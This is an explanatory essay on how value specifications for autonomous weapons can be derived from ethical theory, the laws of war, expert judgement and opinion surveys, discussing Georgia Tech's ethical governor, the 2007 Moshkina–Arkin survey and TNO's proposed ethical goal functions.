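# Deriving value specifications for autonomous weapons from ethical theory and opinion

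## What a value specification for a weapon is and what it can be drawn from

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Guns that defend warships against incoming missiles have worked this way since the 1970s, and countries are now developing and using a wider range of such weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A value specification states the values, rules or weights that a system must follow, precisely enough to design or test the system against them. A value is something a person or group considers important, such as safety, dignity or human control. Human control is the degree to which people decide on, supervise or can stop a weapon's use of force. Since 2006, roboticists, philosophers, social scientists and military agencies have drawn on ethical theory, the laws of war, expert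 judgement and public opinion to try to work out what a value specification for a weapon should contain.

No treaty supplies a value specification for autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a common description of these systems, which Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. Sari notes that in a network of sensors and launchers, one unit may spot the target, another confirm it and a third fire, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. A specification written only for the unit that fires would therefore miss much of the decision. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer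 robots* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in November governments extended the talks by two years without agreeing on firm rules.

The values have to be settled before use because nobody will be there to supply them later. A soldier who sees a child step into the street can lower the rifle, but an autonomous weapon will respond to the child only if its makers have arranged for it to do so. A weapon whose makers specify no values is still not neutral, because they choose which sensors it carries, how long it observes before firing and how much evidence it needs, and each choice makes one kind of error more likely than another. There is also a legal reason to settle the values beforehand. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the same expert group, places the obligations of the laws of war on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

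### From a value to a number

The value "protect civilians" is too general for an engineer to build from. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes the values hierarchy, a tool for turning values into design requirements. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Norms state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. For a weapon, the value of protecting civilians might lead to the norm "do not fire near a hospital". That norm might lead to two requirements: the system withholds fire if its aim point is within 300 metres of a listed hospital, and also if it is less than 95% confident that the object in view is a military vehicle.

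Deciding what a value means is a moral choice, and someone has to make it before deriving anything more specific from the value. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy. A health app designed for privacy as secrecy collects as little data as possible, while one designed for privacy as control lets users decide who sees what. Protecting civilians could likewise mean keeping the total number of civilian deaths low, never aiming at a civilian, or exposing no single person to more than a certain risk. A weapon that meets one of these definitions may badly fail another. For example, one that never aims at civilians may still kill a great many bystanders.

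The norm then determines who is protected. A rule about hospitals leaves out schools, bread queues and unlisted clinics. It also has to cover cases where fighters shoot from the hospital roof.

The last step looks purely technical, and it is where moral choices are easiest to overlook. Engineers can estimate how likely a fragment is to reach a hospital ward from 100, 300 or 500 metres. The estimate does not tell them which likelihood is acceptable, and every extra metre puts more enemy positions out of reach. The confidence threshold contains a similar judgement, which a little algebra brings out. Let *p* be the probability that the object really is a military target, *M* the harm that follows if a real target escapes, and *W* the harm of hitting something else by mistake. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* > *W*/(*M* + *W*). On this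 reckoning a threshold of 95% treats a mistaken strike as 19 times as bad as a missed target. A threshold of 99% treats it as 99 times as bad. Whoever picks the threshold has picked that ratio too, perhaps without ever discussing it. (The reasoning also assumes that the system's stated confidence is accurate, which testers would have to establish separately.)

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide to the same hierarchy, describes these steps as translation from one layer into the next. They are not deductions, so two careful teams can start from the same value and finish with different numbers. The hierarchy is still useful because a reviewer can also trace a number back to the value behind it. Someone who finds "300 metres" in the code can ask what purpose it serves, and then argue about the answer.

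Official guidance tends to leave out the bottom layer. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. It notes that hundreds of guidelines exist, but that these too often describe values in non-specific language and leave developers to interpret them, with inconsistent results. Similarly, in the weapons talks, the 2025 draft told states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, but gave no figure for any of them. The report that replaced it requires human control and judgement, as its chair explained at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves what form this control takes.

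### Three ethical theories and the laws of war

A value specification can start from one of several moral theories. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone affected. Under duty-based ethics (deontology), some acts are forbidden or required even when breaking the rule would produce more welfare overall. Virtue ethics is based on character, and the right act is what a person of courage, restraint and good judgement would do in the circumstances.

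The three are not equally easy to turn into software. Utilitarianism fits naturally with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that a system can choose the highest. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs, is by far the most common choice in work on software agents that reason about values. Their own model is typical. It scores each option separately on every value, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

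*U* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weights represent how much a given person cares about each value. Because the weighted values are added together, a large enough gain on one can make up for any loss on another, which a duty-based theorist denies. A duty-based specification first removes the forbidden options, then lets the system choose among the rest. Virtue ethics supplies neither a formula nor a list of prohibitions. The nearest engineering equivalent is probably to have a system imitate people known for good judgement, and the designer must decide who those people are.

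The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Three of their principles matter most for targeting:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
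- Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon or a better moment, and giving a warning where circumstances permit.

A military adds its own rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how force may be used in a given mission. These can be stricter than the law.

### A rocket launcher beside an apartment block

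A hypothetical case shows how far the theories can diverge. A drone with no radio link is watching a truck parked beside an occupied apartment block. The drone's software assigns a probability *p* that the truck is a rocket launcher with one salvo left. Otherwise it is a crane truck with two workmen in it. A strike would certainly destroy the truck and would kill an expected three residents. If the drone holds fire and the truck is a launcher, the salvo will kill an expected eight people in a nearby town, and the crew will then withdraw.

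A utilitarian who counts civilian deaths compares 3 + 2(1 − *p*) deaths from striking with 8*p* deaths from holding fire. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, so under this specification the drone fires whenever it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends heavily on which deaths are counted and how many there are. If the launcher has a crew of three and their lives count equally, the threshold rises to about 71%. If a strike would kill nine residents instead of three, the drone holds fire even when it is certain.

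Under a strict duty never to knowingly kill innocent people, the drone holds fire at any value of *p*, even if the salvo threatens eighty people instead of eight. A specification based on this duty would require the drone to check for occupants and hold fire if there are signs of people inside the lethal radius. Many duty-based thinkers accept a milder rule, the doctrine of double effect, which forbids aiming at innocent people but can permit harm that the attacker foresees and does not intend, if that harm is not out of proportion to the good achieved. A specification based on that rule might allow the strike, but would probably require much more than 50% confidence.

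Virtue ethics focuses on how a conscientious officer would use the minutes available. The officer might look at the truck from another angle, wait to see whether it pulls away from the building, or ask someone with a better view. A specification based on this conduct consists largely of procedures, such as a minimum observation time and a point at which the system must refer the decision to a person. This drone cannot refer decisions to anyone, so the result may be a rule against launching it over a town.

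The law narrows the options but does not determine which one to take. A launcher is a lawful target, but the apartment block is not. The principle of precaution requires the attacker to verify what the truck is and to look for an angle or warhead that would spare the building. Under the principle of proportionality, a commander could perhaps justify three expected deaths to stop the salvo, but the principle includes no numerical threshold that would settle the matter. The law also does not require anyone to take the shot.

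### Where the missing judgements can come from

Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the crew's lives, how much certainty is enough and how many deaths are excessive. Designers have looked to three sources. One is theory and law, which a designer can try to formalise, as researchers at Georgia Tech did with the laws of war in a software design called the ethical governor. Another is experts, such as military officers, lawyers and ethicists, who have training or experience in decisions of this kind. The third is the public, in whose name armies fight and whose members may live in the apartment block.

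Drawing a specification from experts or the public requires value elicitation, which is any method for finding out which values people hold and how they rank them, such as surveys, interviews, experiments or group deliberation. It usually also requires aggregation, which is combining many people's judgements into one ranking or specification. The results depend on whom the researchers ask, how they describe the situation and how they treat minorities who feel strongly.

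Elicitation yields descriptive claims about what people think is right. The finding that most respondents would hold fire does not by itself establish the normative claim that the weapon ought to hold fire. Van de Poel notes that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. A record of what experienced officers do is also descriptive, and even a correct statement of what the law permits leaves open whether a lawful strike is right. Moving from a descriptive claim to a normative one takes a further premise, for example that affected people are entitled to decide, or that many judgements together tend to be correct. Whether any such premise holds for weapons is disputed.

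### Value sensitive design

Several attempts to specify values for weapons use value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for computer systems. Designers who use it try to build stakeholders' values into a technology from the start, instead of assessing the finished product. The method rests on the view that a technology is never neutral between values. For example, some rifles have a separate safety lever, while some pistols build the safety into the trigger. Both designs serve safety, but the pistol can be fired sooner, which helps its user in an emergency and increases the danger to anyone in front of it.

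The method combines three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them. In conceptual work, they ask which values are at stake, whose they are and what they mean. In empirical work, they find out what the people concerned value and how those people rank their values. In technical work, they examine how a design supports or hinders those values. Stakeholders are direct if they use the system and indirect if it affects them without their using it. For the drone, operators and commanders are direct stakeholders. The residents, the workmen, the townspeople and the enemy crew are indirect stakeholders, though a defence ministry is very unlikely to interview the enemy crew.

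Secrecy is a related obstacle, since weapons design is often classified and outsiders cannot comment on requirements they are not allowed to see. The published work also concentrates on the conceptual and empirical parts. Reports of a team carrying elicited values through to a working design are rare, including in civilian technology. Van de Poel cautions that if the aim is to realise moral values, designers cannot take what stakeholders say at face value. He recommends scrutinising it through collective moral deliberation, so that the designers or their clients do not simply substitute their own values.

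### Ready-made lists of values

Researchers can start from an existing list of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic human values, among them security, power, tradition and benevolence, and described how pursuing some tends to conflict with pursuing others. An-Shou Cheng and Kenneth Fleischmann compared 12 earlier inventories in 2010 and merged them into 16 values, including freedom, justice, responsibility and wealth. Medical ethics has a shorter list, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice.

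Lists like these help ensure that a survey or design team has not left anything out. They help much less with the launcher, because beneficence favours protecting the town, non-maleficence favours sparing the residents, and the medical list includes both without ranking them. Schwartz's psychological theory does address ranking, but it only describes how people order their values, and different people order them differently.

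Van de Poel distinguishes four ways for a designer to handle a conflict between values, and each would change the drone. The first is to put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as the utilitarian did. The second is to set a threshold for each value, such as at least 95% confidence and at most one expected civilian death, and accept any design that meets them all. The third is to respecify a value, for example by reading "protect the town" as a duty to warn it in time to take shelter. The fourth is to invent something that removes the conflict, such as a warhead small enough to disable the truck without harming anyone in the building. The first two need numbers that no list contains. The other two need an acceptable reinterpretation or a workable invention, which may not exist.

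Conflicts between people need different treatment, because stakeholders can disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means or what it requires in a given case. They can negotiate, though van de Poel warns that a compromise may simply reflect the views of the most powerful. He also draws on John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a requirement but disagree about the reasons for it. For example, a pacifist and an artillery officer might both accept a rule that keeps a drone away from towns, the pacifist because she thinks machines should not kill people and the officer because he does not trust the drone's cameras among buildings.

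## The Georgia Tech ethical governor: rules from the laws of war, with an opinion survey alongside

Governments that agree on little else have ratified the Geneva Conventions, which gives the laws of war something of an overlapping consensus. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), proposed writing those laws into the software of an armed robot. The US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Arkin's report to the Army at the end of the project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes his team's two tasks. The team surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public about robots that kill, and built an artificial "conscience" to keep a robot's behaviour within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

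The central part of this conscience is the ethical governor. Arkin named it after James Watt's steam engine governor, which keeps the engine's speed within safe limits. When the robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a convoy, the governor passes the proposal to the weapons, changes it or blocks it. The governor does not start attacks itself. Arkin's team designed it as an add-on so that engineers could fit it to robots with quite different control systems.

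### Rules stored as records

Each rule in the governor is a short record called a constraint. The one that protects cultural property looks like this, with the legal text paraphrased:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No one may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
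| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The software reasons with the type, the activity field and the logical form. The descriptions let a human operator see why the governor blocked an attack. "Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target as an enemy with enough confidence.

A constraint is either a prohibition, which forbids the robot to use lethal force in certain situations, or an obligation, which requires it to, for example whenever it finds an enemy convoy. The governor keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term memory because they hold for every mission. Changing them requires permission from two people. Constraints from the rules of engagement, which include all the obligations, go into a short-term memory that changes with each mission.

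The cultural constraint also shows how a rule can change when it is translated from law into logic. The full description protects buildings, whereas the logical form protects any target near one, including enemy troops beside a church. The Hague Regulations of 1907, whose wording the description echoes, protect such buildings only while no one is using them for military purposes, and the logical form has no such exception. Someone must also decide how near counts as "proximity", as with the 300 metres around a hospital. These changes make the robot hold fire more often than the law requires. That may be sensible in a safety device, but even a rule with a clear legal source contains its programmers' choices.

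### The order of the checks

The robot's perception system gives each possible target a certainty score. Before the mission, someone sets the threshold that this score must reach. A separate module turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "target within kill zone", a kill zone being an area where commanders have authorised attacks. The governor then works through a fixed sequence:

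1. It confirms that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need for it and that a person has accepted responsibility.
2. It compares the certainty score with the threshold. If the score is too low, the robot holds fire, though it may move to get a better look.
3. It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
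4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm acceptable.

In symbols, let *c* be the certainty score, *t* the threshold, *F*₁ to *F*ₘ the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations. A proposed attack reaches the fifth step only if

*c* ≥ *t* and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ)

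One prohibition therefore defeats any number of obligations. Up to this point the governor is a duty-based system.

Requiring an obligation before a robot may kill is a stricter test than the law's. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that permission alone should never be enough, because an obligation has an author and an operator who accepted it, and so people who can be held accountable. They built a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which shows the operator each obligation in plain language before the mission. The operator must accept the obligations one at a time and then type his or her name. During the mission, the operator can stop an attack immediately. Overriding a prohibition takes coded authorisation from two people, though Arkin and his colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave this option out.

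The requirement has a drawback that they do not discuss. A soldier whom the law permits to shoot can still decide not to. Once an obligation applies and no prohibition does, the robot decides only how to attack with acceptable harm. Under a broadly worded obligation such as "engage enemy convoys", it will therefore attack convoys every time the law allows it.

### The search for an acceptable attack

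The principle of proportionality contains no numbers, so the team had to invent some. It graded each target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and set a limit on collateral damage for each grade:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

These values were hypothetical, and the team needed them only to make the program run. But any working governor would need such a table, and neither the law nor the survey provides one. In the example, a grade 5 target justifies even the highest category of damage, whereas under the law harm to civilians matters however valuable the target is.

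The search starts with the weapon most effective against the target. It goes through every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target and tests the prohibitions again at each one, this time against the blast area. For the positions that pass, it estimates what the designers called "carnage", which combines structural damage with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If the table allows that much damage, the governor approves the attack. If not, the search moves to a less effective weapon. When no weapons are left, the robot holds fire.

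This last stage is a utilitarian calculation within duty-based limits. Arkin wanted it to satisfy the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. This principle adds to the doctrine of double effect a requirement that the attacker actively try to reduce civilian deaths and accept some sacrifice to do so.

The program satisfies Walzer's principle only in part. It finds the least harmful position for each weapon it tries, but it stops at the first weapon that passes, without checking whether a smaller one would do less harm. The team's illustrative figures show how much this can matter. Against a small convoy, they gave a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb an effectiveness of 90% and a radius of 2,000 feet within which civilians might be hurt, and a Hellfire missile an effectiveness of 20% and a radius of 20 feet. The area of danger around the bomb is therefore 10,000 times as large, but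 if the table accepts the bomb, the program never checks the missile. The bomb may still be the better choice, since a missile that usually fails may allow the convoy to escape and kill people elsewhere. Precaution requires an attacker to weigh that risk against the harm to civilians near the target, but the program simply tries the weapons in order of effectiveness.

### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's mission simulator. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route over two kill zones, looking for enemy targets with a military necessity of 2. The researchers set its control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

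In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The evidence module produces four statements: the drone has identified the target, the target is inside a kill zone, the target is a gathering of troops, and the target is near a cultural landmark. The first and last statements make the logical form of the cultural constraint true, so the governor blocks the attack at the third step, before it evaluates any obligation or weapon. The drone resumes its route, and the governor reports the cultural constraint as the reason.

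The scenario recreates a real decision by the US military, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, not to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. Arkin and colleagues, who also used this event to test the responsibility advisor, treated the decision as the "ground truth" against which to judge their software. They assumed that the officers had chosen correctly, and the program reproduces that choice.

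The other scenario puts an enemy convoy between a hospital, a heavily populated apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition covers the convoy, and an obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor searches for an acceptable strike. It rejects release positions where the bomb would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, or the apartment building, because the target is not important enough to justify it. It accepts a GBU-12 strike that spares both buildings but may kill anyone in the taxi. No position would have removed all risk to civilians, and the table allows low collateral damage at a necessity of 2.

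Both runs show that the logic does what its programmers intended when it receives correct facts, but they don't show how often the facts would be correct. In the conclusion of his 117-page report on the design, Arkin described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

### The survey and who answered it

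Lilia Moshkina, a researcher in Arkin's laboratory, ran the opinion survey with him in 2007. They recruited people online, through robotics newsletters and conferences, discussion groups, handouts to army cadets, and articles in magazines including *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*). They also e-mailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded. Of the 517 people who responded in total, 430 completed enough of the questionnaire for the researchers to use their answers.

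Of the 430, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. The remaining 116 had none of these and made up the "general public". The first three groups overlap. For instance, 27% of the roboticists also had military experience, so a comparison between roboticists and the military counts some people in both groups.

The respondents were also largely self-selected, since most had to ask for a link to the survey. They were 89% male, and 95% had a positive attitude to technology. Of the 87 incomplete responses, 43% stopped where the questions about acceptable uses of soldiers and robots began, which Moshkina and Arkin attributed to discomfort with the subject. If they are right, some of the strongest objectors may have dropped out, and the results probably overstate how acceptable people found these weapons. The researchers knew the sample was weak and ran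 statistical tests only on the roboticists. Pollsters have since asked representative samples simpler questions.

The questions compared a human soldier, a robot that acts as the soldier's extension because a person controls its use of force, and an autonomous robot that decides for itself. The table gives the percentage of respondents who agreed that each was acceptable in each role:

| Role | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
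|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Sentry | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| Hostage rescue | 92 | 74 | 41 |
| Direct combat | 81 | 68 | 40 |
| Prison guard | 79 | 63 | 40 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 |
| Average | 85 | 73 | 51 |

The 51% average makes autonomous robots look more acceptable than they were, because it includes reconnaissance and sentry duty, where acceptance was higher and a robot can do most of the work without shooting anyone. When Moshkina and Arkin asked about taking human life, in open warfare or covert operations, acceptance fell to 68% for the soldier, 56% for the robot as extension and 33% for the autonomous robot. In the general public group, acceptance of the autonomous robot was 25%.

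Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers, 32% wanted the same standards and 2% wanted lower ones. On whether an autonomous robot could refuse an unethical order, 59% agreed that it could and 25% disagreed. Moshkina and Arkin infer that people may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. That seems to go further than the answers support, because a robot that refuses to fire departs from its commander's wishes only by holding back. The same respondents mostly rejected robots that decide on their own to kill, so many of them may have wanted a human to make the decision to fire and the robot to be able to refuse as a second safeguard.

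### What the survey contributed to the rules

The survey seems to have contributed nothing to the governor's constraint set. Arkin traces the constraints to the laws of war, the rules of engagement and unspecified "other requirements". He presents the survey as a way to help the military decide where such robots are appropriate. Moshkina and Arkin's report on the survey also cites the report on the governor's design, which suggests that the design was written up first.

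Arkin and colleagues base the robot's right to refuse orders on the military doctrine that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders. They cite the survey work only for its definitions of the two kinds of robot, although a majority of respondents supported the right to refuse, which would have made it the easiest feature to base on opinion.

Moshkina and Arkin asked which emotions might benefit a military robot because the design report had already linked emotion to ethical behaviour. Sympathy came first with 59%, ahead of guilt with 49%. The team later built a program that changes the robot's behaviour according to a computed level of guilt.

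The survey could not have filled the most important gaps, because it had no questions about how certain a robot should be before it fires, how many bystander deaths are acceptable when attacking a convoy, or how close to a cemetery a bomb may land. The answers about roles were more usable. Moshkina and Arkin advised keeping robots out of crowd control and hostage rescue, and a ban on crowd control would fit easily into the constraint format. But they offered this as advice about deployment, and it did not become a rule in the demonstrated governor.

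### Are the laws of war enough?

Designers have good reason to take the whole specification from the law. No ethical theory has support comparable to that of the Geneva Conventions, which 196 states have accepted. The law is also public, so designers who follow it are not simply imposing their own morality, and a court can judge the people involved against it.

A written rule has another advantage over a system that learns from examples. Schieman, writing in the philosophy journal *Existenz*, imagines a machine trained on data about legally acceptable actions in war, and argues that it would at best learn something close to the rule against intentionally targeting civilians, not the rule itself. The governor stores the rule in a written record that a lawyer can read.

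A robot that did no more than consistently obey the law would also behave better than some soldiers do. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

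The 66% who wanted higher standards for robots do not clearly contradict any of this. "Higher" could mean fewer breaches of the same rules, which was Arkin's goal. It could also mean rules more demanding than the law. The survey gives some support for this second reading, since 60% thought that additional moral standards should apply to robots, compared with 84% who thought the laws of war should.

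Moshkina and Arkin asked whether it is acceptable to take human life "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war", using the same wording for soldiers and robots. They printed the question in a 2008 paper on the roboticists, also titled *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. The question assumed legal compliance in both cases, yet acceptance fell from 68% for the soldier to 33% for the autonomous robot. Some respondents may not have believed the assumption. The others objected to something that even a perfectly law-abiding governor would not fix, possibly the effect on decisions to go to war. In the full sample, 69% thought that robots would make wars easier to start, and no rule about selecting targets can address that.

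Popular dissatisfaction does not prove that the law is morally inadequate, but the law also has difficulties that do not depend on opinion. Schieman cites unmarked civilian vehicles that appear to be carrying wounded fighters to medical care. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack such vehicles, on the legally defensible ground that the vehicles are not prohibited targets. Yet the law protects medical personnel so that the wounded can get help, which is what the people in these vehicles are providing.

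The governor would handle the case badly. A prohibition on attacking marked ambulances would not apply, an obligation to engage enemy vehicles might, and the search for a weapon would begin. A programmer could add a prohibition that covers unmarked vehicles carrying the wounded. But the reason for adding it would come from a view about what the law is for, which the text alone does not provide. (Some philosophers go further and hold that no set of rules can capture moral judgement.)

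The governor's obligations raise a related problem, because each army writes its own rules of engagement. A careful army and a brutal one could install the same governor and long-term memory but load very different obligations into the short-term memory. The prohibitions would hold the brutal army to the legal minimum, provided it did not edit them, but nothing in the design would require more of it.

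The law works best in this design as a source of prohibitions, but it did not supply the whole specification. Arkin's team added the requirement of an obligation, the principle of double intention, the distance around a landmark and the table of acceptable damage, and each addition required a moral or military judgement.

### The assumption that the robot knows whom it is looking at

Every step after the second depends on the robot having identified its target correctly. If the robot labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will correctly apply its rules to the wrong label. The designers called accurate discrimination a major assumption of their research. They thought it would eventually be possible, and they described the governor as a way to act ethically on target identifications made by another system.

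The assumption is demanding because being a combatant is a legal status that may not be visible. A civilian can lose protection by taking part in the fighting, and a fighter gains it by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. A camera image shows a man with a rifle in both cases, so the robot has to determine what he is doing and often what he intends.

A system with a high accuracy rate can still be wrong about many of the people it labels as fighters. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of fighters and wrongly labels 5% of civilians as fighters. In a district of 1,000 adults, 50 of them fighters, it will label about 48 of the fighters and about 48 of the 950 civilians as fighters, so about half the people it labels as fighters will be civilians. A certainty score that was accurate on a test range where half the figures were fighters would be far too high here, and comparing it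 with a threshold would not reveal the error.

A further weakness is that the governor can permit an attack when it lacks information about a reason to hold fire, even though it holds fire when the target is uncertain. The cultural constraint blocks an attack only if the evidence module reports a landmark nearby. If the cemetery is not on the map and the sensors do not recognise it, the constraint presumably stays false and the governor moves on to the obligations.

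In 2010, Arkin responded to doubts about discrimination by comparing robots with human soldiers. He believed that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. He also gave reasons why they might eventually identify targets better. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. Engineers can give it sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and it can combine information from many sources quickly. It need not feel fear or anger. It can also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought that this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. He nevertheless listed superior target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remained.

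The comparative standard is reasonable, because an army that rejects an imperfect robot may send an equally imperfect soldier. Schieman criticises it for asking only for improvement on the status quo. Its main weakness here is the evidence. The figures from Iraq concern soldiers' conduct and attitudes, and a robot's lack of anger does not help it distinguish a shovel from a rifle. The point about waiting is stronger, since an expendable machine has more time to look. Error rates for robots and soldiers in comparable situations would show whether the extra time and sensors make up for a poorer understanding of human behaviour, but the Georgia Tech project measured neither.

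### From a governor to a readiness score

The researchers are continuing similar work, although they now concentrate on testing weapons. Arkin and Alan Wagner, who helped build the responsibility advisor, have joined two Lockheed Martin engineers on a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under a fiscal year 2025 contract. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose giving commanders a score for how ready a weapon is, legally and ethically, for a particular mission.

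The score combines a number with optional letters. A zero means the proposed use is illegal, and a one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum, although legal compliance has no natural unit for measuring them. The letters stand for abilities that go beyond what the law requires: A for double intention, B for honour, C for assurance about the justice of the war itself and D for help with difficult choices.

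The team thus acknowledges that the law is not the whole specification. For example, the law may allow a soldier to shoot back in self-defence when a child soldier opens fire, but there may be another way out, and the team wants a weapon's evaluation to consider that. The team also considers whether a lawful strike would turn a population against the attacker for a generation. These additions come from just war theory, virtue ethics and military tradition. The team does not cite the 2007 survey, although most respondents wanted such weapons held to a higher standard than soldiers.

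To produce the score, Arkin and colleagues break the claim that a weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until they can check each one against evidence. Much of the evidence comes from simulating many variations of a mission. They record how well the weapon senses its targets separately from how it reasons about the context and about whether to attack. This means they now test for discrimination, which the governor's designers had assumed. Their worked example is again the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi.

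## Ethical goal functions: a utility function built from society's moral judgements

The Georgia Tech governor needed a written rule for every kind of situation in which it might have to hold fire. Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the Ministry of Defence, argue against this approach in the military journal *Militaire Spectator*. They say that nobody can foresee every situation, and that when two rules conflict, someone still has to weigh the consequences. They propose that a country's legislature do this weighing in advance by setting how much each value counts in a mathematical formula, the ethical goal function. Military systems would then choose whichever action scores highest.

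Elands and colleagues illustrate this utility function with a self-driving car that balances travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. The car may take a different route if the weights or the traffic change. For a weapon, the aim is to make the decisions that qualified people would make with enough time and information.

### Who writes the function and who uses it

The proposal divides the work among several parties:

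| Party | Task |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Writes the ethical goal function, including the laws of war, and keeps it up to date |
| Government and military authorities | Set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for a mission |
| Commander | Writes a mission goal function that complies with all of these |
| Weapon | Predicts the results of possible actions and selects the plan with the highest score |
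| Manufacturer | Tests the weapon against the functions before deployment |
| Courts | Decide who answers for unlawful acts |

Humans keep control mainly by writing the functions, which the weapon may never change. During the mission, the commander can also ask how the weapon would act in hypothetical situations, approve or veto its plan, and abort the mission if it goes wrong.

Elands and colleagues leave open how the weapon should treat uncertainty. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing ten civilians, while another will certainly kill two. A weapon that compares average deaths would pick the first plan (one versus two), while one that compares worst cases would pick the second (two versus ten). Elands and colleagues mention both methods as technical options, but choosing between them is as much a moral decision as choosing the weights.

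The proposal has advantages over current practice. Armies already use software to estimate collateral damage, and commanders often don't know what its designers chose to count or ignore. Charities, allies and courts could inspect and debate a published goal function. But an enemy could also read it and place launchers beside whatever it protects most.

The veto is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because anyone who uses it against a plan that follows the function becomes accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to explain the decision in court. Elands and colleagues want to relieve commanders of moral pressure, which they think can make commanders over-cautious. But commanders who know they will have to defend only their vetoes have just as strong a reason to approve a plan when the function is wrong as when it is right.

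Some attacks also leave no time for a veto. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, call the alternative "human-before-the-loop", in which people settle the values beforehand and the system then acts alone. In their scenario, dozens of drones carrying grenades attack a United Nations compound as refugees walk towards it. The commander shoots down only the drones that are not above the refugees, until she loses the camera picture that shows her where the refugees are. She then switches the defences to fully automatic. The system still receives the camera's data and will not attack drones above people, although it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

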